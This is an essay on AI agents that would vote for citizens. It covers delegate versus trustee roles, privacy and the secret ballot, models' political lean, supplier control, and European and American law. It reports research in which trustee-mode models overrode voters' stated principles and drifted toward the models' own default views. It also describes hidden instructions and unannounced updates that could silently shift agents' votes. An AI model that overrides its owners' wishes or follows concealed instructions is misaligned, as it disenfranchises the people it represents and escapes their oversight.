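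A model can usefully predict how citizens will vote without being appointed by them, as long as nobody counts its predictions as votes. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (Cerina and Rouméas, 2025) defends detailed AI election polls against objections, including those about privacy and autonomy. A person can prove a poll wrong by voting differently on election day, but not if the prediction has already been counted as her vote.

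Voting also differs from selling a house because a vote helps decide what other people must do. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that a vote is a trust, to be used for the public good rather than as the voter pleases. If Mill was right, Ines's consent alone doesn't settle whether she may hand her vote to a model. Her neighbours have to obey the result too, and they could reasonably want it to come from people who had considered the question.

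In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman describes a related argument about self-determination. People might feel alienated from laws they had no part in making, even if an AI government reliably served their interests. Lechterman admits that it is unclear how much weight this argument deserves, since many people might accept the alienation in exchange for much less injustice. Parliaments have a milder form of the same problem because, as Low and colleagues put it, representation means that decisions are made "*for* people rather than *by* them".

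### The comparison with unconscious patients

Doctors have debated a similar proposal since the 2000s. When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled 16 studies in which people guessed a patient's or relative's treatment choices in imagined situations, and found the guesses were right 68 per cent of the time. Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate the choice from what similar patients say they want. Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested training a language model on the patient's own writing instead.

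The main argument for these tools is that somebody has to guess what the patient would want, and a more accurate guess respects the patient more. Critics object that the tools may rely on what is typical of a group rather than on the patient's own reasons. That objection is weaker against a model trained on the patient's writing, and relatives' guesses can be crude too.

A voter like Ines differs from the patient in three ways. She is awake and has a phone, so the council can ask her what she wants, which the hospital can't do with the patient. She can also abstain and the council will still reach a result, whereas the hospital has to decide, because withholding treatment is itself a decision about the patient. Finally, her vote affects the whole town, while the treatment mostly affects the person whose wishes the model predicts.

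In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets others make many decisions for an adult who lacks the capacity to make them, including about medical treatment, but it does not permit anyone to vote on that adult's behalf.

A competent voter who expects to be out of reach is a harder case. Before spending three months on a ship, she could read a proposal and leave her agent written instructions to vote for it. This resembles a postal vote, because she has made the decision and somebody else only delivers it. If the agent had to predict her view of a proposal that appeared after she sailed, her only decision would have been to appoint the agent.

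### Delegate or trustee?

An owner who appoints an agent also has to tell it what to aim for. A delegate does what the represented person says, and a trustee does what it judges to be in that person's interest. Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that an MP who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. Those voters could get rid of a trustee whose judgement they disliked, and Burke withdrew from the 1780 contest there because he was going to lose.

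In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much an AI model's role changes its votes. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 Independents). Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on behalf of each person on 15 policies, and on a version of each policy reworded to take the opposite side.

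Ten of the policies were contested: raising the minimum wage, regulating abortion, considering race and gender in hiring and admissions, universal healthcare, compulsory sex education, eating less meat, more immigration, longer prison terms, a pension for everyone over 65, and housing for homeless people. The researchers judged that experts largely agree on the other five: genetically modified food, vaccination for schoolchildren, tariffs, fluoride in water, and limits on carbon emissions.

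As a delegate, the model read the biography and predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a yes and a no would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. The researchers then combined the scores:

value of a result = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

The weight on the long term, w, is between 0 and 1. The trustee votes for the result with the higher value. In another version, the model scored each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers varied how much the later periods counted.

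One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it gave a yes vote 55 points for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. If the long term has weight w and the short term 1 − w, yes scores 55 + 15w and no scores 75 − 25w. The trustee votes no if w is below 0.5 and yes if it is above, so whoever sets w decides Maria's vote.

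The researchers also asked each model about the policies without giving it a biography, to find its default answer. When the trustee gave heavy weight to the long term, its votes moved towards that default. On the contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its default for 63 per cent of voters when it was a delegate and 83 per cent when it was a trustee. The other models' figures rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. Averaged across the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

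The defaults were mostly liberal, so the change was largest for Republicans and for people on low incomes:

| Imaginary voters | Votes matching the model's default, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustee looked better on the five policies on which experts agree. The share of Republican votes that matched the experts rose from 68 to 87 per cent, and average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. But the models' default answers on these policies almost always matched the experts' answers, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees were following the evidence or drifting towards their defaults, as they did on the contested policies. To separate the two, researchers would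 need policies on which the model's default is wrong.

Some of the trustees' votes also contradicted each other. GPT-4o mini voted for a universal state pension for nearly everyone. It also voted yes for 81 per cent of the same people on a reworded version, which said that people should earn pensions individually and the government should not provide them universally. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model, the smaller of the two GPT models, couldn't score benefits reliably. All four models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

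The voters were all invented, so no real person could say whether the trustee had served them well. The trustee's objective is also a problem. Margaret, another imaginary Republican, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose the universal pension because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it voted for the pension because she would get the money. Many people vote against their own financial interest on principle, and a trustee that overrides them has misunderstood what they were voting for. Burke thought an MP should judge what was good for the whole nation, not what each voter stood to gain.

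### Three different votes for one citizen

Suppose the council offers three plans for the street outside the school that Ines's children attend. Her agent has three kinds of information, and each supports a different plan:

| Information | What it contains | Vote it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Past likes | She has liked forty posts about car-free streets | Close the street to cars at school times |
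| Present statement | "Leave it as it is, my father drives the children" | No change |
| Long-term interest | Her father is 81 and may soon stop driving; the parking charge would pay for a school minibus | Charge for parking |

Ines's statement should override her likes. She made it recently and about this street, whereas the likes were only evidence of what she might say if asked. Giving forty likes more weight than that one sentence would be a basic mistake in a preference model, even if likes predicted most of her other votes well.

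The minibus case is harder, because she may not have heard about it. The agent should tell her and ask again. If she still wants no change, an agent acting as a delegate votes for no change, while one acting as a trustee votes for the charge anyway. She could have good reasons that the agent doesn't know about, such as her father having told her that driving the children is the best part of his day.

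If the citizen doesn't reply before the deadline, the agent should follow her statement, since it is all she has said about the question. If she had made no statement, the agent should probably abstain, because someone who likes car-free streets in general may not want one where her father parks.

There is a case for letting people choose a trustee in advance. Ines might tell her agent to vote for whatever will be best for her family in ten years, even if she grumbles about it, much as people lock money into a pension because they don't trust themselves to save. The agent would be respecting her wishes by following that instruction. But she should still be able to overrule any single vote, and the company that supplies the agent should not make it a trustee by default.

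### Views that do not exist yet

This assumes that Ines has a view to represent. Like Schneier and Sanders, many political theorists think that people form their views by arguing, so a model trained before the argument can't contain the result. Lechterman makes this objection to Hidalgo's proposal, saying that public debate helps separate people's impulses and prejudices from what they believe on reflection. Revel and Pénigaud similarly stress that the setting of a decision shapes people's preferences, which are seldom there to be measured objectively. They think AI could help people find agreement, but warn against making its results binding.

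A court would not let a juror send a model of his attitudes to crime in his place, even if the model usually predicted his verdicts, because his job is to hear the evidence. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) similarly warns against automating parts of the democratic process that have value apart from the results they produce.

But nobody requires voters to behave like jurors. They can vote from habit, or for the better-looking candidate, and their ballots count the same as everyone else's. If a party loyalist may vote the same way for fifty years without listening to an argument, it is hard to see why Ines's agent should have to deliberate. So a vote can be valid without being considered. A country could still lose something if most votes became automatic, because at present at least some voters listen and change sides.

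Hidalgo answers that agents could produce more debate. A newspaper or a university might publish how a "congress of avatars" would vote on a wealth tax, and people could argue about the result. That is a fair defence of unofficial trials, but a weaker one of binding votes, where the predictions would end the debate.

Collins also describes agents that only advise their owners. Someone who wants both lower taxes and better schools could discuss with the agent which matters more, as a patient does with a doctor who explains that no treatment is both gentle and fast. Collins worries about where helping people face contradictions becomes persuading them. Still, an adviser can help someone form a view, which a preference model can't do by predicting one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly favors AI that helps citizens express and understand views over AI that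 speaks for them.

The objection is therefore strongest on new questions, where models' predictions also tend to be less accurate. If an owner has held the same opinion on abortion for thirty years, her agent is reporting a judgement she has made, but it has to make one up on a subject she has never thought about.

### Who answers for the vote

Voters can question an MP in public and vote the MP out. Lechterman points out that politicians have to compete for approval, so they are in principle accountable to all their constituents equally. Besides voting, MPs negotiate, sit on committees and meet people affected by a bill, and somebody would have to do that work in a legislature of agents.

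An agent can't feel shame or lose a career, but its owner can dismiss it immediately and could demand a reason for every vote, which gives her more control over it than she has over her MP. Defenders can add that nobody can make a citizen justify her vote in a referendum, so an agent that casts that single vote for her should need to answer only to her.

That seems right for a referendum, but a problem arises when agents replace the legislature. If millions of them passed a bad housing law, each owner could dismiss her own agent, but nobody would be responsible for the law as a whole. When the four Cypriot MPs voted without consulting their app's users, party members knew whom to blame, and the MPs apologised. A legislature of agents would need people with the power to withdraw a bad law and a duty to explain it.

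People on the losing side also need to see how they lost. They can follow a count of ballots, but they can hardly follow a calculation inside a language model. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* warns that such systems could displace fair and transparent procedures, particularly where people disagree deeply and have unequal power. A council could reduce the problem by publishing a simple count of the agents' votes, but not even an expert could fully explain why each agent voted as it did.

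### Delegating to a person instead

Liquid democracy, in which people pass their votes to somebody they trust, keeps a human in charge of each vote. A citizen can delegate her vote on every subject or only one, and she can take it back at any time. This gives her much of the flexibility of an AI agent, with a delegate who can listen to arguments, answer her questions and live with the result.

The weakness of liquid democracy is that a few people can accumulate many votes. In LiquidFeedback, the system Germany's Pirate Party used, a few members collected far more delegated votes than anyone else. Kling and colleagues (2015) found that these "super-voters" seldom used their power to overturn what most of the others wanted.

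A group can make worse decisions by delegating even if everyone picks somebody better informed. Suppose 101 residents must answer a question that has a right answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. If they all vote, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all delegate to one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, the group will be right only 80 per cent of the time, because its decision depends on one opinion instead of 101 independent ones.

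*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports two experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and liquid democracy did worse than having everyone vote. The paper also cites theoretical results that serious harm is unlikely if people delegate in realistic ways, for instance to those who are better informed. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* notes that participants find it hard to judge how good a possible delegate is.

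Preference agents could concentrate voting power again, but less visibly than in the Pirate Party, whose members could see who their super-voters were. A thousand agents that ran on one model and had little information about their owners would vote much like a single super-voter with a thousand votes. Agents with detailed information about their owners would avoid most of this problem, because their votes would differ as much as the owners' views do.

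### Losing the habit of judging

An agent that votes well for several years gives its owner less and less reason to follow politics. A speaker in a transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive, compares delegating deliberation to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. The speaker accepts that deliberation between simulated citizens has produced very good policies, but objects that real citizens get no practice at deliberating.

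It is also a practical problem, because the safeguards for preference agents mostly depend on owners who can spot a bad vote. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of skill loss among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes could explain part of the drop, and looking for growths is a very different skill from judging a bill. But these were trained specialists who used their skill every week, and most citizens get far less practice at politics.

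Defenders can reply that citizens have little practice to lose. Someone who votes once every few years and ignores politics in between might learn more from an agent that sent her a short explanation each week. Hidalgo says that people learn to make political decisions by taking responsibility and trying, and he hopes that a better interface would make them more aware of proposed laws. This could happen only if owners read what their agents send, and revisions on Habermolt are rare, which isn't encouraging.

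An agent could protect its owner's judgement by sometimes leaving the vote to her. It might pick six proposals a year at random, show her the arguments on both sides and ask her to vote before revealing how it would have voted. If the agent was right about her vote three times out of four, they would disagree about once or twice a year, and each disagreement would give her a reason to look at its other votes. If she skipped a question, the agent should abstain on that proposal, so that she would have to use her own judgement occasionally to keep her full influence.

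## Who controls the agent and the data it learns from

Even when an agent asks Ines to vote before showing her its own choice, it has already predicted her vote and stored the prediction on a computer that somebody else may control. Better predictions also need more private information, such as the long interviews that Park and colleagues used.

A model of Ines reveals more than a record of her past votes, because it can predict her answers to questions nobody has asked her yet, such as whether she would support a strike at her workplace. Anyone with access to the model can get a thousand such predictions without her knowing. A party could use them to find and discourage its rivals' supporters, and a state could use them to list likely opponents.

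Suppose an employer gets hold of the models of 200 staff before a vote on a higher minimum wage. Sixty of the staff support the increase, and the models are right about 85 per cent of people on each side. They correctly classify 51 of the 60 supporters, but also wrongly classify 21 of the 140 opponents as supporters. The employer can punish all 72 before the vote. The 21 can't clear themselves afterwards, because a secret ballot gives them no way to prove how they voted.

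### What the secret ballot protects

A secret ballot stops other people from finding out how somebody voted, and it stops voters from proving how they voted. The second protection makes bribery and threats unreliable, because a voter can take the money, or promise to obey, and then vote as she likes. Before Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, a landlord could check how his tenants had voted. Mill regarded a vote as a trust, so he wanted voters to cast it in public, where others could hold them to that trust. Public voting is reasonable only where nobody has the power to punish voters for their choice.

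An agent can predict a vote in advance and report it afterwards, and it also lets vote buyers pay to set its instructions. A buyer could pay Ines £50 a year to paste his instructions into her agent, and its weekly reports would confirm that she was keeping the bargain. With paper ballots, he would have to find her again at each election and take her word for how she voted.

### Buterin's privacy tools

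Buterin has proposed technical protection for the personal agents he wants DAOs to use. "Without privacy, governance becomes a social game", he wrote, according to The Block. AMBCrypto reports that his plan includes zero-knowledge proofs, secure multi-party computation and trusted hardware.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In a typical voting design, Ines's software picks a long secret number, and the organisers put a scrambled version of it on the voters' list. Nobody can recover the number from the scrambled version. When she votes, her software proves that she knows the number behind one of the entries, without revealing which. It also attaches a tag calculated from her number and the name of the vote. A second ballot from her would carry the same tag, so the organisers would reject it.

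These proofs hide Ines's vote from people she doesn't want to tell. MEXC reports that they guard against coercion and bribery, but they do so only partly, because if Ines gives a buyer her secret number, he can recalculate the tag and find her ballot. The proofs also don't keep her vote secret if her internet address identifies her, or if all twelve members of a small group vote the same way.

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers work on data that none of them can read. In the simplest version, each voter splits a vote (1 for yes, 0 for no) into three random-looking numbers and sends one to each of three servers. The numbers add up to the vote if everyone keeps only the last two digits:

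| Voter | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, yes | 37 | 88 | 76 | 201 | 01 |
| Farid, no | 15 | 60 | 25 | 100 | 00 |
| Grace, yes | 90 | 04 | 07 | 101 | 01 |
| Server's total | 42 | 52 | 08 | 102 | 02 |

The servers publish only their totals, which together give two yes votes. The number on any one server reveals nothing about Ines, but if all three operators secretly pool their numbers, they can read every vote. An operator could also falsify its server's total unless the system includes further checks. Running a whole language model this way is possible but far slower than usual, because the servers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation.

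Trusted hardware is faster. Part of a chip keeps its memory encrypted, even from the computer's owner, and signs a statement of which program it is running. Ines's phone checks the signature before sending her file, the model reads the file inside the protected area, and only the vote comes out. She then has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers used an attack they called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD chips, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the computer, which data centre staff have.

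### Protecting human votes instead

Some critics agree with Buterin that voters are tired but want people to keep voting for themselves. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* describes a plan in which humans cast the votes, AI programs can only read and analyse, and the running totals stay encrypted until 8 p.m.

The plan relies partly on MACI, an existing voting system that addresses the problem of the shared secret number. A MACI voter can secretly replace her voting key, after which votes cast with the old key don't count. Ines could sell her old key, but the buyer couldn't tell whether it still worked. MACI still needs a coordinator who can read the votes but not falsify the result. Buterin has written that a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation could eventually remove the need for such trusted people. The technique remains impractical, according to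 Cryptopricing's *Vitalik Buterin says obfuscation could unlock private onchain crypto voting*.

BeTrueCore's design is untested, and some of it is hard to defend. It would weight votes by the "quality of ethical judgments", which would give great power to whoever assesses that quality. It would also have people make seven decisions a day, taking up to two hours, although Buterin says they are too tired to vote once a week. A council could still adopt the simpler idea of encrypting human votes and limiting AI to giving advice.

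### What a supplier can change

Encryption can keep outsiders away from Ines's file, but the company behind the model still controls how the model turns the file into a vote. It can retrain the model, replace it overnight or add instructions that customers never see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, began inserting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

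Users noticed that change within hours because it was absurd. Suppose instead that agents using one model cast 60 per cent of the votes, and an update makes each of them two percentage points more likely to vote yes. Overall support would rise by 1.2 points, enough to turn a 49.2 per cent minority into a 50.4 per cent majority. Ines's agent would vote differently on about one bill in fifty, so she would have no reason to suspect anything. This could happen without the company intending it or its engineers knowing about it.

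### Which way the leading models lean

Tests of models' political lean give different results, mainly because they use different tasks. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. The models agreed most with left-wing parties. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the official summaries, and most sided most often with centre and centre-right parties. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally often. A council that chose a model by its questionnaire results would know little about how it votes on bills.

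Other tests of chatbots' political leanings also show no clear pattern. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on Swedish issues. Five were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in a Washington Post test on American political questions, even Grok leaned left more often than not, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of cases.

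The most striking recent result comes from Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. In October 2026 it asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in US elections and told them to name one candidate. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives figures for 479 races, with three answers from each model per race:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
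| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

When the models chose between the main parties, GPT picked the Democrat 97 per cent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 per cent of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) adds that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT (Сизов (2026), *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). ChatGPT refused the question, as did Grok's app. This is a fair defence of ChatGPT, but it is weak here because a company building preference agents would normally use the developer interface.

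Search results seem to have strongly influenced Grok's answers. Grok found material on X for 41 per cent of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 per cent. When the researchers turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races. A supplier could therefore move votes by changing which websites its agents read, without changing the model.

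### Whether an owner's views override the lean

Convovo's models knew nothing about the voter, but a personal agent would have information about its owner. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested how far instructions can shift a model's political positions. They gave seven leading models descriptions of 12 political characters, from moderate to extreme, and had each model answer 70 questions in character. The character accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in economic positions and 93 per cent in social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 per cent.

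This is good news for anyone who wants an agent to follow its owner, but the figures make the models look better than they are, because Bućan and colleagues chose characters who differed widely, which makes the character's share of the variation large. A small share of the variation can also decide an election. Suppose owners' positions on a 100-point scale follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, and everyone above 50 votes yes. If suppliers' leanings have a standard deviation of three points, they account for 1.4 per cent of the variation. Yet a supplier that moved every agent up by three points would raise support from 50 to about 55 per cent.

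The form of the instructions matters too. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model to take a left-wing or right-wing position changed most models' answers little. Giving it examples of political questions with answers worked better, especially with larger and newer models. An agent's file should therefore probably include some of its owner's choices as well as a description of her politics.

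Moderates may be the hardest to represent. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models told to be centrist answered much as they did with no instructions, although their answers to individual questions placed them on the libertarian left. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation of Korean elections in which 97 per cent of moderate voters chose progressive candidates. The moderates split about evenly after the researchers rewrote the instructions, but the new instructions told the model that moderates were about equally likely to vote for either side. The instructions therefore largely determined the result, and a supplier could influence an agent's choices in the same way.

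Real voters' views don't remove the problem either. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, and how much each issue mattered to them. They compared its recommendations with a simple formula:

match with a party = −(sum over issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

The parties' positions came from political scientists' ratings. Gemini chose the same party as the formula for 68 per cent of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of all voters, compared with 19 per cent for the formula. For the left-wing Die Linke, the figures were 2 per cent for Gemini and 5 per cent for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with other right-wing parties.

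If agents had voted this way, the AfD would have gained about 600 of the 6,022 votes without anyone changing their mind. The error also runs against the left-wing lean found with most questionnaires, so a supplier that corrected for that lean would have made the error worse. Three issues are a crude basis for a vote, and the formula doesn't establish what anyone really wants. Even so, following Gemini's advice would have moved just over half of the voters to a party closer to their views on these issues, and about 12 per cent to one further away. People with little education or little interest in politics would have benefited most.

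Chatbots that remember their users seem to adapt to them only slightly. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 Americans who put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with memory on and off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the result measures how it presents information, not how it would vote on a user's behalf.

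### Would more suppliers help?

Switching to another supplier might not help Ines much if she distrusts her current one, because leading models give similar answers. Barmettler compared models from 19 families on the Swiss questionnaire and found that their answers agreed more closely (92.3 per cent) than those of politicians from the same party (88.6 per cent). There was no detectable difference between Chinese and Western models. If a town's agents ran on ten such models, each from a different supplier, they might still make much the same errors.

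Grok and GPT show that suppliers can also differ sharply. That gives people a choice, but somebody who picked an agent because it was cheap could end up with one that favours a party without realising it. A supplier's political leaning can also change after people have signed up. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots that had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. If Ines leaves her supplier, she should at least be able to take her file with her.

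Running an open model on her own computer would give her more control, because nobody else would hold her file and the model would change only when she installed a new version. The model would still have whatever lean it got from training, though, and anyone who could force her to unlock the computer could still question it. The small models that run on ordinary laptops may also adapt to her less well, since Bianchi and colleagues found that small and older models adapted little or unpredictably.

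### Published instructions and outside audits

Suppliers could publish the instructions they give their models, since even a short instruction can affect the answers. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall and two colleagues in which a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral. After the South Africa episode, Musk's company began publishing Grok's instructions. But Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in 2026 Convovo's researchers noticed additional hidden instructions in some of their requests to Grok. The agent should therefore also save the complete text that the model received before each vote, so that an auditor can compare it with the published instructions.

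Companies already audit their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of it. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence about voting. Audits of written answers also depend on who grades them. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them had not done what the user asked.

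Votes are easier to audit because anyone can count them. Detecting a two-point shift reliably by comparing agents' votes with their owners' views would take about 5,000 owners, if the agents are right three times out of four. An auditor could instead run the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 invented profiles and the same bill. If 3 per cent of the votes changed from no to yes and 1 per cent from yes to no, the two-point shift would be clear. This test would catch a biased update, but not a bias that both versions share. The auditor would also need to test the version that citizens use, without warning the supplier.

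### A duty of loyalty

A supplier of preference agents could owe its users a duty like the one that bars a lawyer from secretly working for the other side. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2021) argue that companies should not use people's data or design their products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. The law could forbid the supplier of a voting agent from selling access to a user's file, taking money to favour a proposal or changing the agent's instructions without telling the user.

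Khan and Pozen (2019) object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users' interests. This objection is strongest against companies that make their money from advertising, and weaker against a company whose only business is charging users for an agent. A fiduciary duty to users should also refer to what the agent's owner has asked for. If it referred only to her "best interests", a supplier could cite it as a reason to overrule her. The duty would not address honest errors that thousands of agents share.

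### What European law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal political opinions, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is explicit consent, though a law can also permit processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection extends to sensitive facts that people could infer from other data. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that pressing "like" makes a person's opinion public only if she deliberately chose settings that show it to everyone. A council therefore could not simply turn residents' old likes into political profiles.

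The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It is unclear whether an agent's vote is such a decision, since a vote is mainly a decision about a bill. But the agent would use its owner's only vote, so a cautious supplier would ask for her explicit consent and let her intervene.

These rules still apply to an agent that Ines instructs herself if a company hosts it, because the company is processing her political opinions. If she runs the agent on her own computer for her own use, the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity probably applies.

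The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. From 2 December 2027, suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm has applied since February 2025.

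An agent that recommends how to vote could well be high-risk under the Act. An agent that only carries out its owner's instructions is a less clear case, because the Act's drafters were thinking of systems that influence voters, not ones that vote. Such an agent affects the result, but in the same sense as a postman who delivers a postal ballot. An agent that infers its owner's politics from her data has a weaker case for an exemption, since the Act allows none for listed systems that profile people. In either case the duties would fall mainly on the supplier, because the Act does not regulate people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Votes in companies and DAOs are probably outside the high-risk category.

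### What American law covers

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. California's privacy law treats religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive but does not list political opinions. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a supplier that deceives its customers, for instance by selling files it had promised to keep private.

Federal law makes it a crime to pay people for voting in federal elections or to intimidate them over how they vote, and using an agent would not excuse someone who buys votes. A July 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to care what the current administration considers neutral.

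The federal rule most relevant to an agent's vote, in the Help America Vote Act of 2002, requires voting systems in federal elections to let the voter check her choices privately and independently before the system casts and counts her ballot. An agent that voted while Ines was asleep would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, even if she had written its instructions herself.
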